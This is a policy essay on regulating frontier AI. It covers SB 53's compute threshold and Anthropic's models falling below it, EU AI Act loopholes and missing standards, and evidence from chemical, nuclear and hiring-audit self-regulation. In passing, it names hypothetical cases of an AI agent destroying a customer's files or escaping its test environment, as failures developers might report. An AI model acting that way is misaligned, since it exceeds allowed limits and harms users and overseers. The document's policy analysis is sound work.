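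The opposite seems to have happened at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026)). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that some were well below 10^26 (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)).

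SB 53 still doesn't cover these models when operations are counted as the law requires. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that cites a clarification by McCandlish. This matters because reinforcement learning now takes up a lot of computation, so a figure that left it out could have been misleading.

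A single model above the line makes a company a frontier developer. Anthropic said "most" of its models fall below the line, so some may be above it, and a commenter on backslashN's post guessed that the Mythos and Fable models were. The company may therefore be covered, but that does little for the models below the line, because SB 53 ties nearly every duty to a developer's frontier models. According to the National Law Review, for instance, a developer must produce a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. The table assumes a large developer with at least one model above the line.

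| SB 53 duty | Does it cover the developer's models below 10^26? |
|---|---|
| Transparency report at release | No |
| Safety framework | Not required. If the company's framework covers them anyway, it could face a penalty for breaking it |
| Regular summaries of risk from internal use | No |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | No. The law encourages these reports but doesn't require them |
| Ban on false statements | Mostly not for claims about the model's risks. Yes for claims about following the framework |

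The framework row matters most because Anthropic could write a framework that applies to all its powerful models, and California could then arguably enforce it for models the law doesn't otherwise reach. But that coverage would be voluntary, and Anthropic could later narrow it.

A developer that has never started training a model above the threshold has no obligations under the act. IT之家 reported that McCandlish also linked the threshold to the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in falling outside regulation, a point California's own review had raised.

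If SB 53 exempts some of the most capable models, California mainly loses information. The law doesn't require models to meet a particular level of safety, and according to an analysis for the California Assembly, it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' disclosures. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. With those exemptions, officials will receive the least evidence about models that are both powerful and cheap to train, which may be the ones other developers can copy soonest.

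### How the EU's compute threshold differs

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is lower, so it covers many models that fall below SB 53's. If a Claude model took 5 × 10^25 operations, it would be exempt from SB 53's model-by-model duties, but the AI Act would presume that it posed systemic risk. Anthropic would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model would meet it. Anthropic could try to persuade the Commission that the model wasn't dangerous enough to deserve the label, but the Act's four duties for such models would apply in the meantime.

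The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold based on factors such as benchmark results or the number of business users. The EU's threshold is therefore another precise rule with a broad standard behind it. Companies can use the standard to argue that a model above the threshold should be exempt, and the Commission can use it to include a model below. The standard only works if someone at the Commission notices the model and has time to assess it.

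The two laws may also count computation differently. The preamble to the AI Act includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53's definition doesn't mention. A developer could spend 2 × 10^26 operations training a large model, then use its answers to train a smaller one with 4 × 10^25. The smaller model may gain much of the larger one's ability while staying below California's threshold. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, asked whether the original training should count in such a case, and found no answer in the AI Act. If both models belong to one company, the large one still brings the company under SB 53. A company that trained only the small one, on answers from a rival's model, could fall outside the law altogether.

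### Evasion or an outdated line?

A company can end up with a model just below the computing threshold by becoming more efficient, which it would want to do even without the rule because computation is expensive. Yet commentators often treat such a model as evidence of evasion.

Results that bunch just below a threshold can be a sign of evasion. In Gujarat, the auditors' pollution readings clustered just under the legal limit, and Nvidia's H20 chip scored 2,368 against a threshold of 2,400. Anthropic hasn't published a figure for each model, but it says some were far below 10^26, and a company trying only to avoid the law would not need to go that low. Anthropic also volunteered the information and has asked for a lower threshold since June 2026. McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^25 might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently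 than they do. None of this rules out evasion by other companies, whose training figures are secret. Wachter warned in 2024 that the EU's threshold would encourage developers to tune models to fall below it without making them less dangerous.

A principle against avoidance, like the one Braithwaite proposed for tax, could cover a developer that split up a training run to stay below the threshold, but not one that found a better training method. To cover the second developer, legislators have to change the threshold or measure something else.

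Lowering the threshold may not help for long. If, for illustration, better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year, a model that once needed 10^26 operations would need about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. A threshold of 10^25 would therefore cover models of that ability for about two years.

Lower computing thresholds also cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, objected in October 2026 that a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection has some merit for any fixed threshold. But a revenue test like SB 53's can spare start-ups the heaviest duties, and if a start-up can build a model as capable as the ones that worry regulators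 today, the company's small size alone is a weak reason to ignore it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the discussion but pointed out that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A limit on loss would account for more efficient pretraining but miss any capabilities a developer added afterwards. Tests of dangerous capabilities measure the potential for harm more directly, but a company can't run them before the model exists.

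California has a slow procedure for updating its definitions. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, which it must do every year, starting by 1 January 2027 (State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The department stopped accepting public comments for the first review on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to a committee of the California Assembly (2025). In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold itself through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object.

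There is still a case for California's approach. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law's clear, limited scope but accepts that the definition of a frontier model needs work. Companies can plan around a published number, and officials can't quietly extend the law to firms they dislike. However, outsiders can't easily verify who is covered, because developers usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons. The department has to consider whether such verification is possible under California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's figures, so they probably believed SB 53 covered more models than it did.

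### New York's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 specifies precisely what a bias audit must contain. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants have had to get an independent audit every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, and the employer must post a summary online. If a tool selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the summary shows a ratio of 0.75 for women.

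In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool, so fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit that the students could find.

The other 95 percent may not have broken the law. The city applies it only where a tool's score replaces human judgement, overrules it, or counts for more than any other factor. An employer whose managers consider the score alongside other factors can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and doesn't have to explain why to anyone. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is violating the law, is exempt, or doesn't use such a tool.

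Employers also had reasons to interpret the law narrowly. An audit that showed a large disparity could help rejected applicants sue under discrimination law, while the first fine for failing to post an audit is at most $500. The city mostly waited for complaints, and applicants who don't know about a tool are unlikely to complain about it. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

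The scope of Local Law 144 isn't especially vague on paper, but whether it covers a hiring tool depends on how much weight managers give the tool's score, which is known only inside the company. If employers had been required to register every hiring tool and state why they considered any of them exempt, inspectors would have had a list of tools and exemption claims to check. California could similarly require AI developers to report the training compute of their most capable models, including those below 10^26 operations.

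### New Zealand's leaking homes

In the early 1990s, New Zealand replaced detailed building requirements with a national code that described the results buildings had to achieve. For example, walls and roofs had to keep out water that could cause damage, but builders could choose how. They could follow an official design that automatically satisfied the code, or persuade the local council or a private certifier that another design would work as well.

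Many builders put up houses with flat, plaster-like walls, little or no roof overhang, and no gap behind the cladding for water to drain. Water got in and rotted the frames. In 2009 the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, with a plausible range of 22,000 to 89,000, and put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion.

These leaking houses plainly violated the code's requirement to keep water out, so the wording had no gap. The requirement was hard to enforce because a council or certifier had to judge from drawings and brief site visits whether an unfamiliar design would stay dry for years, and the evidence arrived long after the owners had moved in. Some builders also hired and paid their own certifiers, which created the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat's audits. In *Performance-based regulation and regulatory regimes* (2003), the political scientist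 Peter May blamed weak accountability more than the idea of regulating by results.

A specific rule also contributed. New Zealand had normally required chemically treated timber in house frames, but a 1995 technical standard accepted untreated, kiln-dried timber. This timber is adequate if it stays dry but decays quickly if it gets wet, so the standard removed a safeguard against leaks that nobody expected.

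British Columbia had a similar crisis in the same period, with thousands of leaking apartments, although Canada's building code was more prescriptive than New Zealand's. That makes it hard to blame New Zealand's broad wording alone. New cladding methods and poor inspection seem to have caused leaks under both kinds of code.

New Zealand's government later tightened oversight, introduced licences for builders and brought back treated timber. It kept the performance-based code but made the official designs for keeping out water much more detailed. This seems a sensible model for AI safety, since a developer could use an approved method or show that its own was equally safe. Judging a developer's own method would require assessors who could recognise a weak argument even when it was made confidently, which New Zealand's councils often couldn't do.

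### The EU's missing technical standards

The EU planned a similar division of work for the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring and border control. The Act states broad requirements, including accuracy, human oversight and good data. European standards bodies were supposed to turn these into technical standards, and a company that followed them could presume it complied with the law.

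The standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, according to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, and the Commission proposed postponing parts of the EU AI Act to 2027 and 2028. Until the standards are published, providers must decide what a requirement such as adequate human oversight means. If a dispute reaches court, the provider's documents may be the most detailed account of what the law requires. Just Security argues that companies are in effect writing the standards by which their own systems are judged.

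Unlike the drug laws, the Act covers the conduct, but a regulator can't readily say that a 10 percent error rate is too high when nobody has settled what rate is acceptable. Just Security cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of the harm that can result. A tax agency used an algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. No published standard for acceptable error rates or human review existed to force an earlier correction. A standard might not have stopped officials determined to pursue the families, but it would have given critics a specific requirement to cite.

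Wachter, a law professor at Oxford, found further loopholes in the Act's text. A provider can escape the high-risk duties by deciding for itself that its system performs only, for instance, a "narrow procedural task", and it can sell the system without waiting for a regulator to agree. Even when the duties apply, most providers of high-risk systems in areas such as education and employment certify themselves. They must look for bias in their data, but the Act doesn't define bias or specify how to measure it or how much is acceptable. Companies are also heavily represented on the committees that write the standards.

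Wachter compares the Act's treatment of general-purpose models to telling villagers that their well contains lead and leaving them to buy filters. On this view, a better law would set a limit for lead and make somebody clean the well. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rules for the most powerful models, whose providers must mitigate systemic risks as well as disclose information, but it fits the lighter duties for other models better. Wachter analysed the text in 2024, before most of it applied, and so identifies ways companies could avoid the law rather than cases in which they did.

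Wachter predicted that as training methods improved, models below the compute threshold would rival GPT-4, then one of the few models above it. That prediction has held up well. Anthropic's disclosure fits it, although the disclosure concerns California's higher threshold.

California may soon have to write its own standards. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that it, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards for all AI developers and require independent testing (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). This would address Wachter's complaint about companies judging themselves. But the EU's experience suggests that legislators should decide in advance what happens if the standards are late. For example, a simple interim standard could apply automatically, so that companies wouldn't gain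 from delay.

### Patterns and missing successes

The precise rules in these cases mostly failed where they used a number as a proxy for the harm and the regulated company could redesign its product to meet the number without reducing the harm. Tightening the number helped only for a while with chips, but the EU made more progress with diesel cars by measuring emissions on the road. The broad requirements failed because companies could decide for themselves whether they were covered or had done enough, and nobody checked until much later.

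Precise rules were not always quicker to fix than broad ones. The American government revised its chip limits after about a year, but European regulators did not put on-road limits into force until 2017, years after researchers began reporting high emissions. New Zealand took about a decade to respond to its leaking homes. The chip limits were probably easy to correct because Nvidia announced its new products, so officials could see the problem immediately. Anthropic's disclosure has given California a similar chance to correct its compute threshold.

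We can't infer from these cases how often either kind of rule fails, because researchers and journalists write about rules that went wrong, and few people study limits that companies obeyed. For example, the BMW that mostly met its emissions limit is far less famous than the Volkswagens that broke theirs. Of the studies described here, the survey of New York employers comes closest to a fair sample, because the researchers checked a large group without selecting known offenders.

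The record may also make precise rules look worse than they are, because their failures are easier to see. Anyone can see that a chip scoring 2,368 falls just below a threshold of 2,400, but no such number shows that a company has interpreted "adequate" too generously. The failure of a vague duty can look much the same as compliance until a house rots or a family is wrongly accused.

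## Voluntary programmes and binding rules in other hazardous industries

American chemical companies must report their plants' toxic releases and worst accidents to the federal government, whether or not they belong to a voluntary safety programme. Researchers can therefore compare members with non-members. Nobody can yet make this comparison for frontier AI, so the chemical industry offers some of the closest evidence on whether voluntary protocols reduce accidents.

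### The Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association for chemical makers responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that all members had to adopt. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that only 14 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry by 1990, down from 30 percent a decade earlier.

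The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Members had to make an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, but each company decided how large a reduction to make. King and Lenox pointed out that a company could comply by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the codes.

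AI companies have similar freedom over their own safety protocols, although SB 53 now penalises large developers for breaking theirs.

### Members' pollution

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's reported emissions with the amount they predicted from its size and type of product.

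Companies that polluted more than others in their type of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members also improved more slowly than non-members. But when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. This stricter test depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up members' progress than that it slowed them down.

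Over the same decade, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A member could therefore have truthfully advertised a large improvement since joining, even if the programme had no effect.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. A company's hidden reasons for joining a voluntary programme might also affect its pollution. One method they used to try to address this problem relied on conditions at the company's other plants. For example, if local officials pressed Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow would have less to lose by joining a programme that promises cleaner plants, so it would be more likely to join. But that pressure would give Dow no direct reason to clean up a plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant changed after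 Dow joined, the programme would therefore be a more plausible cause.

On average, members' plants had 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the difference was equal to roughly four years of reductions. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found increases of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution per employee, but only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither the draft nor the later paper found that membership made plants cleaner on average.

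The method assumes that Dow doesn't use what it learns in New Jersey to clean up its operations in Louisiana. If Dow did, the programme would look more effective than it was, so an error in this assumption couldn't explain why members appeared to do worse.

King and Lenox suggested that joining might reduce a company's effort because membership makes good and bad companies look alike, so campaigners and regulators may put less pressure on the bad ones. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after Responsible Care began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others. The programme thus seems to have given the industry's reputation some protection, but this finding doesn't show that it made people living near the plants safer.

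### Members' accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies, again between 1988 and 2001, and counted accidents that killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* reports a raw rate of 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year for members, against 1.12 for other companies. But a programme can reduce its members' accidents and still leave them with a higher rate than other companies if riskier companies join it.

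In a hypothetical industry, risky plants have three accidents per 100 plants a year and safe plants have one. If 70 percent of members' plants are risky, but only 30 percent of non-members' plants are, members will average 2.4 accidents and non-members 1.6 before the programme has any effect. A programme that prevented a quarter of members' accidents would bring their average down to 1.8, which is still above 1.6, so it would look ineffective. If mostly safe companies join instead, a useless programme will look effective.

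Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a federal air pollution rule to correct for selection. The rule required companies to cut certain hazardous air pollutants whether or not they joined the programme, which also demanded pollution cuts. Joining therefore added less of a burden for companies that released a lot of those pollutants. The equipment that removes them from waste gases does little to prevent falls or tank explosions, so the rule should have affected accidents only by changing which companies joined.

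With this correction, the programme reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 member plants a year, or 69 percent. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched member plants with similar non-member plants, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100. If members would otherwise have had about 2.25 accidents per 100 plants (the 1.59 they had plus 0.66), that is a reduction of roughly 30 percent.

The larger estimate is hard to take literally. It implies that without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate at non-members. The same method gives an estimate of 6.70 for the kinds of accidents that the codes addressed most directly, which can't exceed the total because they are a subset of it. The main result was also only weakly significant, and there was no clear effect on fatal accidents. The study provides some evidence that Responsible Care reduced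 accidents, but little that the reduction was as large as two-thirds.

### Why one programme could have opposite results

An explosion damages the company's own plant, injures its workers, and may raise its insurance and legal costs. Toxic releases mostly affect other people, and the law didn't restrict several of the chemicals in the pollution data. Preventing accidents was also often cheaper than cutting pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that managers could prevent many accidents by focusing more on safety, whereas cutting pollution usually meant buying equipment or redesigning production.

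For example, suppose a company is considering two precautions that each cost $1 million and prevent $3 million of harm. The first prevents an explosion. The company would bear $2 million of that harm, so the precaution saves it $1 million overall. The second prevents pollution, but the company would bear only $200,000 of the harm and so loses $800,000 overall by preventing it. A voluntary programme can alert managers to the saving if they have overlooked it, but gives them much less reason to accept the loss.

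To get that attention, Responsible Care required chief executives to sign the yearly safety reports, and executives from leading companies put pressure on laggards at regional meetings. The workplace safety agency inspected members and non-members under the same law, so the accident study measured what a voluntary programme added to binding rules.

Differences in measurement may explain part of the contrast. Deaths and hospital admissions are harder to overlook than emissions, and King and Lenox acknowledged that members might have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully.

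If this explanation is right, voluntary AI protocols should work best against failures that hurt the developer, such as the theft of its model weights or an agent destroying a customer's files. They should work less well when most of the victims are outsiders, for example if a criminal used a model to help make a biological weapon.

### Adding outside certification

In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002), an industry representative answered critics by saying that Responsible Care had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme that included outside verification. From 2005, every member also had to have a third party certify its management system.

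This seemed to address the programme's main weakness, but two later studies found no clear benefit. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) followed 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' accidents after 2005 with the change at other companies. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) made a similar comparison for emissions at 821 plants. In both studies, any difference was small enough to be due to chance.

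Serious accidents are rare, so Li and colleagues could have missed a modest effect on them. They are less likely to have missed an effect on emissions, which plants report every year. A likely reason for finding none is that certifiers checked whether a company had a proper system for managing its risks, rather than whether it had reduced them. A plant can have excellent procedures for reviewing its emissions and still emit the same amount. An AI audit could have the same flaw if it confirmed that a developer had a process for assessing dangerous capabilities but didn't examine how well the safeguards worked.

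### State laws that required companies to plan

Legislators can also require companies to plan for their own risks. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) compares Responsible Care with a section on chemical accidents in the US Clean Air Act. Both focus on how companies manage risk, but only the Clean Air Act section is binding.

During the 1990s, 14 American states passed binding laws of this type for toxic chemicals. Plants had to review their production and draw up their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Massachusetts, for instance, required companies to write a plan but not to carry it out. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used the differences between states to test these laws on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants covered by the laws cut their toxic releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to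 change their production to create less toxic waste. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a separate study of state and federal pollution-prevention programmes, also found that they could affect toxic releases.

Bennear's study is the closest of these to a test of enforced self-regulation. Responsible Care also asked companies to plan, but its members' pollution didn't improve any faster. This suggests that the legal duty made a difference, although the studies aren't directly comparable. Bennear looked at all kinds of manufacturing and measured releases in total pounds, so a plant could do well by cutting a large amount of a mild chemical. The states that passed these laws may also have put more pressure on polluters in other ways.

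The result is modestly encouraging for SB 53, which goes further than Massachusetts did by requiring large developers to follow the safety protocols they write. But the plants in Bennear's study already had to report their releases each year, so they could see which chemicals to cut. AI developers have no comparable measure of catastrophic risk.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's requirements wasn't enough, and recommended that the industry police its own standards of excellence. Later that year, utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American utility with a nuclear plant is now a member.

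INPO's experts visit each plant, examine how it operates and compare it with the best plants. These evaluations took place about every 17 months at the time of *NRC's Relationship with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. INPO expected members to meet broad objectives that went beyond the legal minimum, but didn't tell them how. It also collected reports of faults and warned other operators about those that could recur at their plants.

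INPO has no legal power over its members, but it rates each plant, and other utilities' chief executives learn which ones perform poorly. Insurers also use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Devanney, a blogger who is highly critical of the government regulator, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The federal Price-Anderson Act also requires all operators to contribute if one of them has an accident whose costs exceed its own insurance, so each utility has a direct financial interest in how safely the others run their reactors.

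The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up INPO's work with the power to fine operators and shut down reactors. The sociologist Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". NRC inspectors at each plant read INPO's evaluations and check that the utility has reported any significant safety problems to the NRC. King and Lenox noted that INPO had twice given its assessment of a member to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

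### Did INPO make reactors safer?

Many people close to the nuclear industry think INPO made it safer. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections were far more intrusive than the NRC's and that today's level of safety depended on them. Camacho also cited a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. But in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gave the utilities' own staff most of the credit for the industry's improvement.

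The evidence on INPO is weaker than the evidence from chemical plants because every nuclear utility joined, leaving no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own requirements after Three Mile Island, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The fall in unexpected shutdowns is a good sign, but shutdowns reflect reliability as well as safety.

The absence of another American meltdown is weaker evidence of INPO's effect than it seems. About 100 reactors have operated for more than 45 years since Three Mile Island, or roughly 4,500 reactor-years. If the risk were one meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of having none in that time would be about 1 percent. If it were one per 10,000, the chance would be about 64 percent. The record therefore makes a high risk unlikely, but it doesn't show whether INPO reduced a risk that was already low.

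INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage.

Confidentiality is another weakness, although operators may be franker with INPO because it keeps its reports from the public. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry, so the public may not have known about these problems. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway.

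The arrangement is now under strain. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. The newcomers have different designs, and some said it was too early to commit. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect plants less, partly because it considers the industry's safety culture strong. That culture developed under a strict regulator and may not survive under a weaker one, especially among companies that have never run a reactor.

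After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling, and the commission's co-chair said it would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010)).

### Voluntary effort under the threat of regulation

Companies often make voluntary improvements because they expect stricter treatment if they don't. In 1991, under its 33/50 programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Innes and Sam (2008) found signs that companies made cuts to get gentler enforcement, avoid boycotts and prevent new regulation, but no sign that they did so to attract environmentally minded customers. This gives some reason to doubt that customers will reward careful AI developers,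 although AI buyers may behave differently.

If the threat of regulation leads companies to act, some of a voluntary programme's results are due to the law that might replace it. Comparing members with non-members can't measure this effect, because the threat may influence both groups.

Existing laws can have a similar effect. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and over-compliance*, found that credible enforcement led plants to go further than the law required. Many already below their legal pollution limits cut their discharges further after regulators fined somebody else. A manager who can't control pollution perfectly has a reason to leave a wider margin below the limit when fines become more likely.

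Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act keep their promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to do so.

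One explanation for why surveillance helped and explicit threats didn't is that a company facing punishment will promise whatever makes the problem go away, whereas a company that volunteers is more likely to mean it, and regular inspections then keep its efforts from slipping. This fits the gradual approach that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. It also means that self-regulation works worst for the companies that most need to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

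### How much do voluntary programmes achieve overall?

Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) summarised research on voluntary environmental programmes. Some researchers found the programmes quite effective, others found no benefit, and others found that they made pollution worse. Results differ even between studies of the same programme, such as 33/50, because researchers corrected for selection in different ways.

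*Reality Check*, a 2007 collection of case studies edited by the economists Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer, found that voluntary environmental programmes mostly produced modest gains of about 5 percent, with no convincing evidence of dramatic ones. That figure is a useful rough guide for ordinary pollution, but for a catastrophic risk, 5 percent would be a small improvement if a company could have prevented most of the danger.

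### Which of these conditions exist among AI developers?

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King says successful programmes share outside pressure from campaigners or a possible law, impartial checks on compliance, and a way to revise their rules. The nuclear and chemical cases add some conditions that are harder to copy.

| Condition | Where it existed | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
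|---|---|---|
| The company bears much of the cost of a failure | Chemical accidents, nuclear power | Partly. Outsiders would bear most of the cost of a catastrophe |
| Companies help pay for each other's accidents | Nuclear power | No comparable arrangement |
| Companies hardly compete with each other | Nuclear power, when INPO began | No |
| Expert inspectors have deep access | Nuclear power | Starting, with Anthropic's adoption of embedded evaluators |
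| A regulator can stop dangerous operations | Nuclear power | In the EU, the Commission can have a model withdrawn. SB 53 gives California no such power |
| Members and non-members must report harm | Chemical accidents and toxic releases | Starting, but SB 53 doesn't require incident reports for models below its compute threshold |

The lack of competition may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Most of the utilities that founded INPO had local monopolies, so their engineers could inspect each other's reactors without helping a competitor. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's newest model would learn a lot that OpenAI could use. AI developers would therefore need independent inspectors, who might struggle to match the developers' technical knowledge. Sharing fault reports, as INPO's members do, should be easier, because a developer can describe how an agent escaped its test environment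 without revealing how it trained the model.

Insurance might be easier to arrange. A law could require frontier developers to pay into a common fund for large accidents, with higher payments from those that did badly in independent inspections. Each developer would then lose money when a rival was careless. But insurers would have little past data for setting the payments, and the fund might be too small to cover the worst catastrophes.

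The threat of regulation is more credible in the EU and California than at the US federal level, where the government has preferred a voluntary accord. Responsible Care's record on pollution suggests that such an accord will achieve little where precautions are expensive and mostly benefit other people.

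## Audits of what AI companies promised and did

The AI industry has nothing like the chemical industry's release data, so researchers who study AI companies' promises mostly rely on what the companies publish about themselves. Three audits have used this material to examine the companies' 2023 promises to the White House, the wording of their safety protocols, and their safety practices in general.

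### The promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. The commitments included testing new models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting their models' limitations. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. For each question, they gave a company a point only if they found enough evidence in what it had published by the end of 2024. The 16 companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent.

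The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of them scored zero. (A table in the paper puts the average at 23 percent because it shows full marks for Palantir, which scores zero in the text.) A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security may say little about it to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues still thought most companies could say more, because for each security question at least one company had published adequate evidence.

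High scores can mislead too. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92 percent, but half of the companies didn't make models that produce either, so most of them passed automatically. Each question also counts equally, so a company earned as much credit for supporting education programmes as for testing its models for every danger on the White House's list. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they did all of that testing.

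All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps them advertise. Only two had shown that they shared non-public safety information with the government. This resembles Responsible Care, where companies did more when they benefited themselves. The pattern isn't perfect, because companies also benefit from rewarding outsiders who report flaws, yet the average on that commitment was just 34 percent.

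Two researchers scored every answer separately and disagreed on about a quarter of them, largely because the commitments were vague. For example, companies had promised to work on "protecting children", and Meta got the point for its partnerships with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse material. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments fit each company's business and specify a goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. They also recommended regular public progress reports.

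Vagueness is probably a bigger problem in a voluntary promise than in a law. No court will settle what the promise meant, so the company can go on claiming to have kept it.

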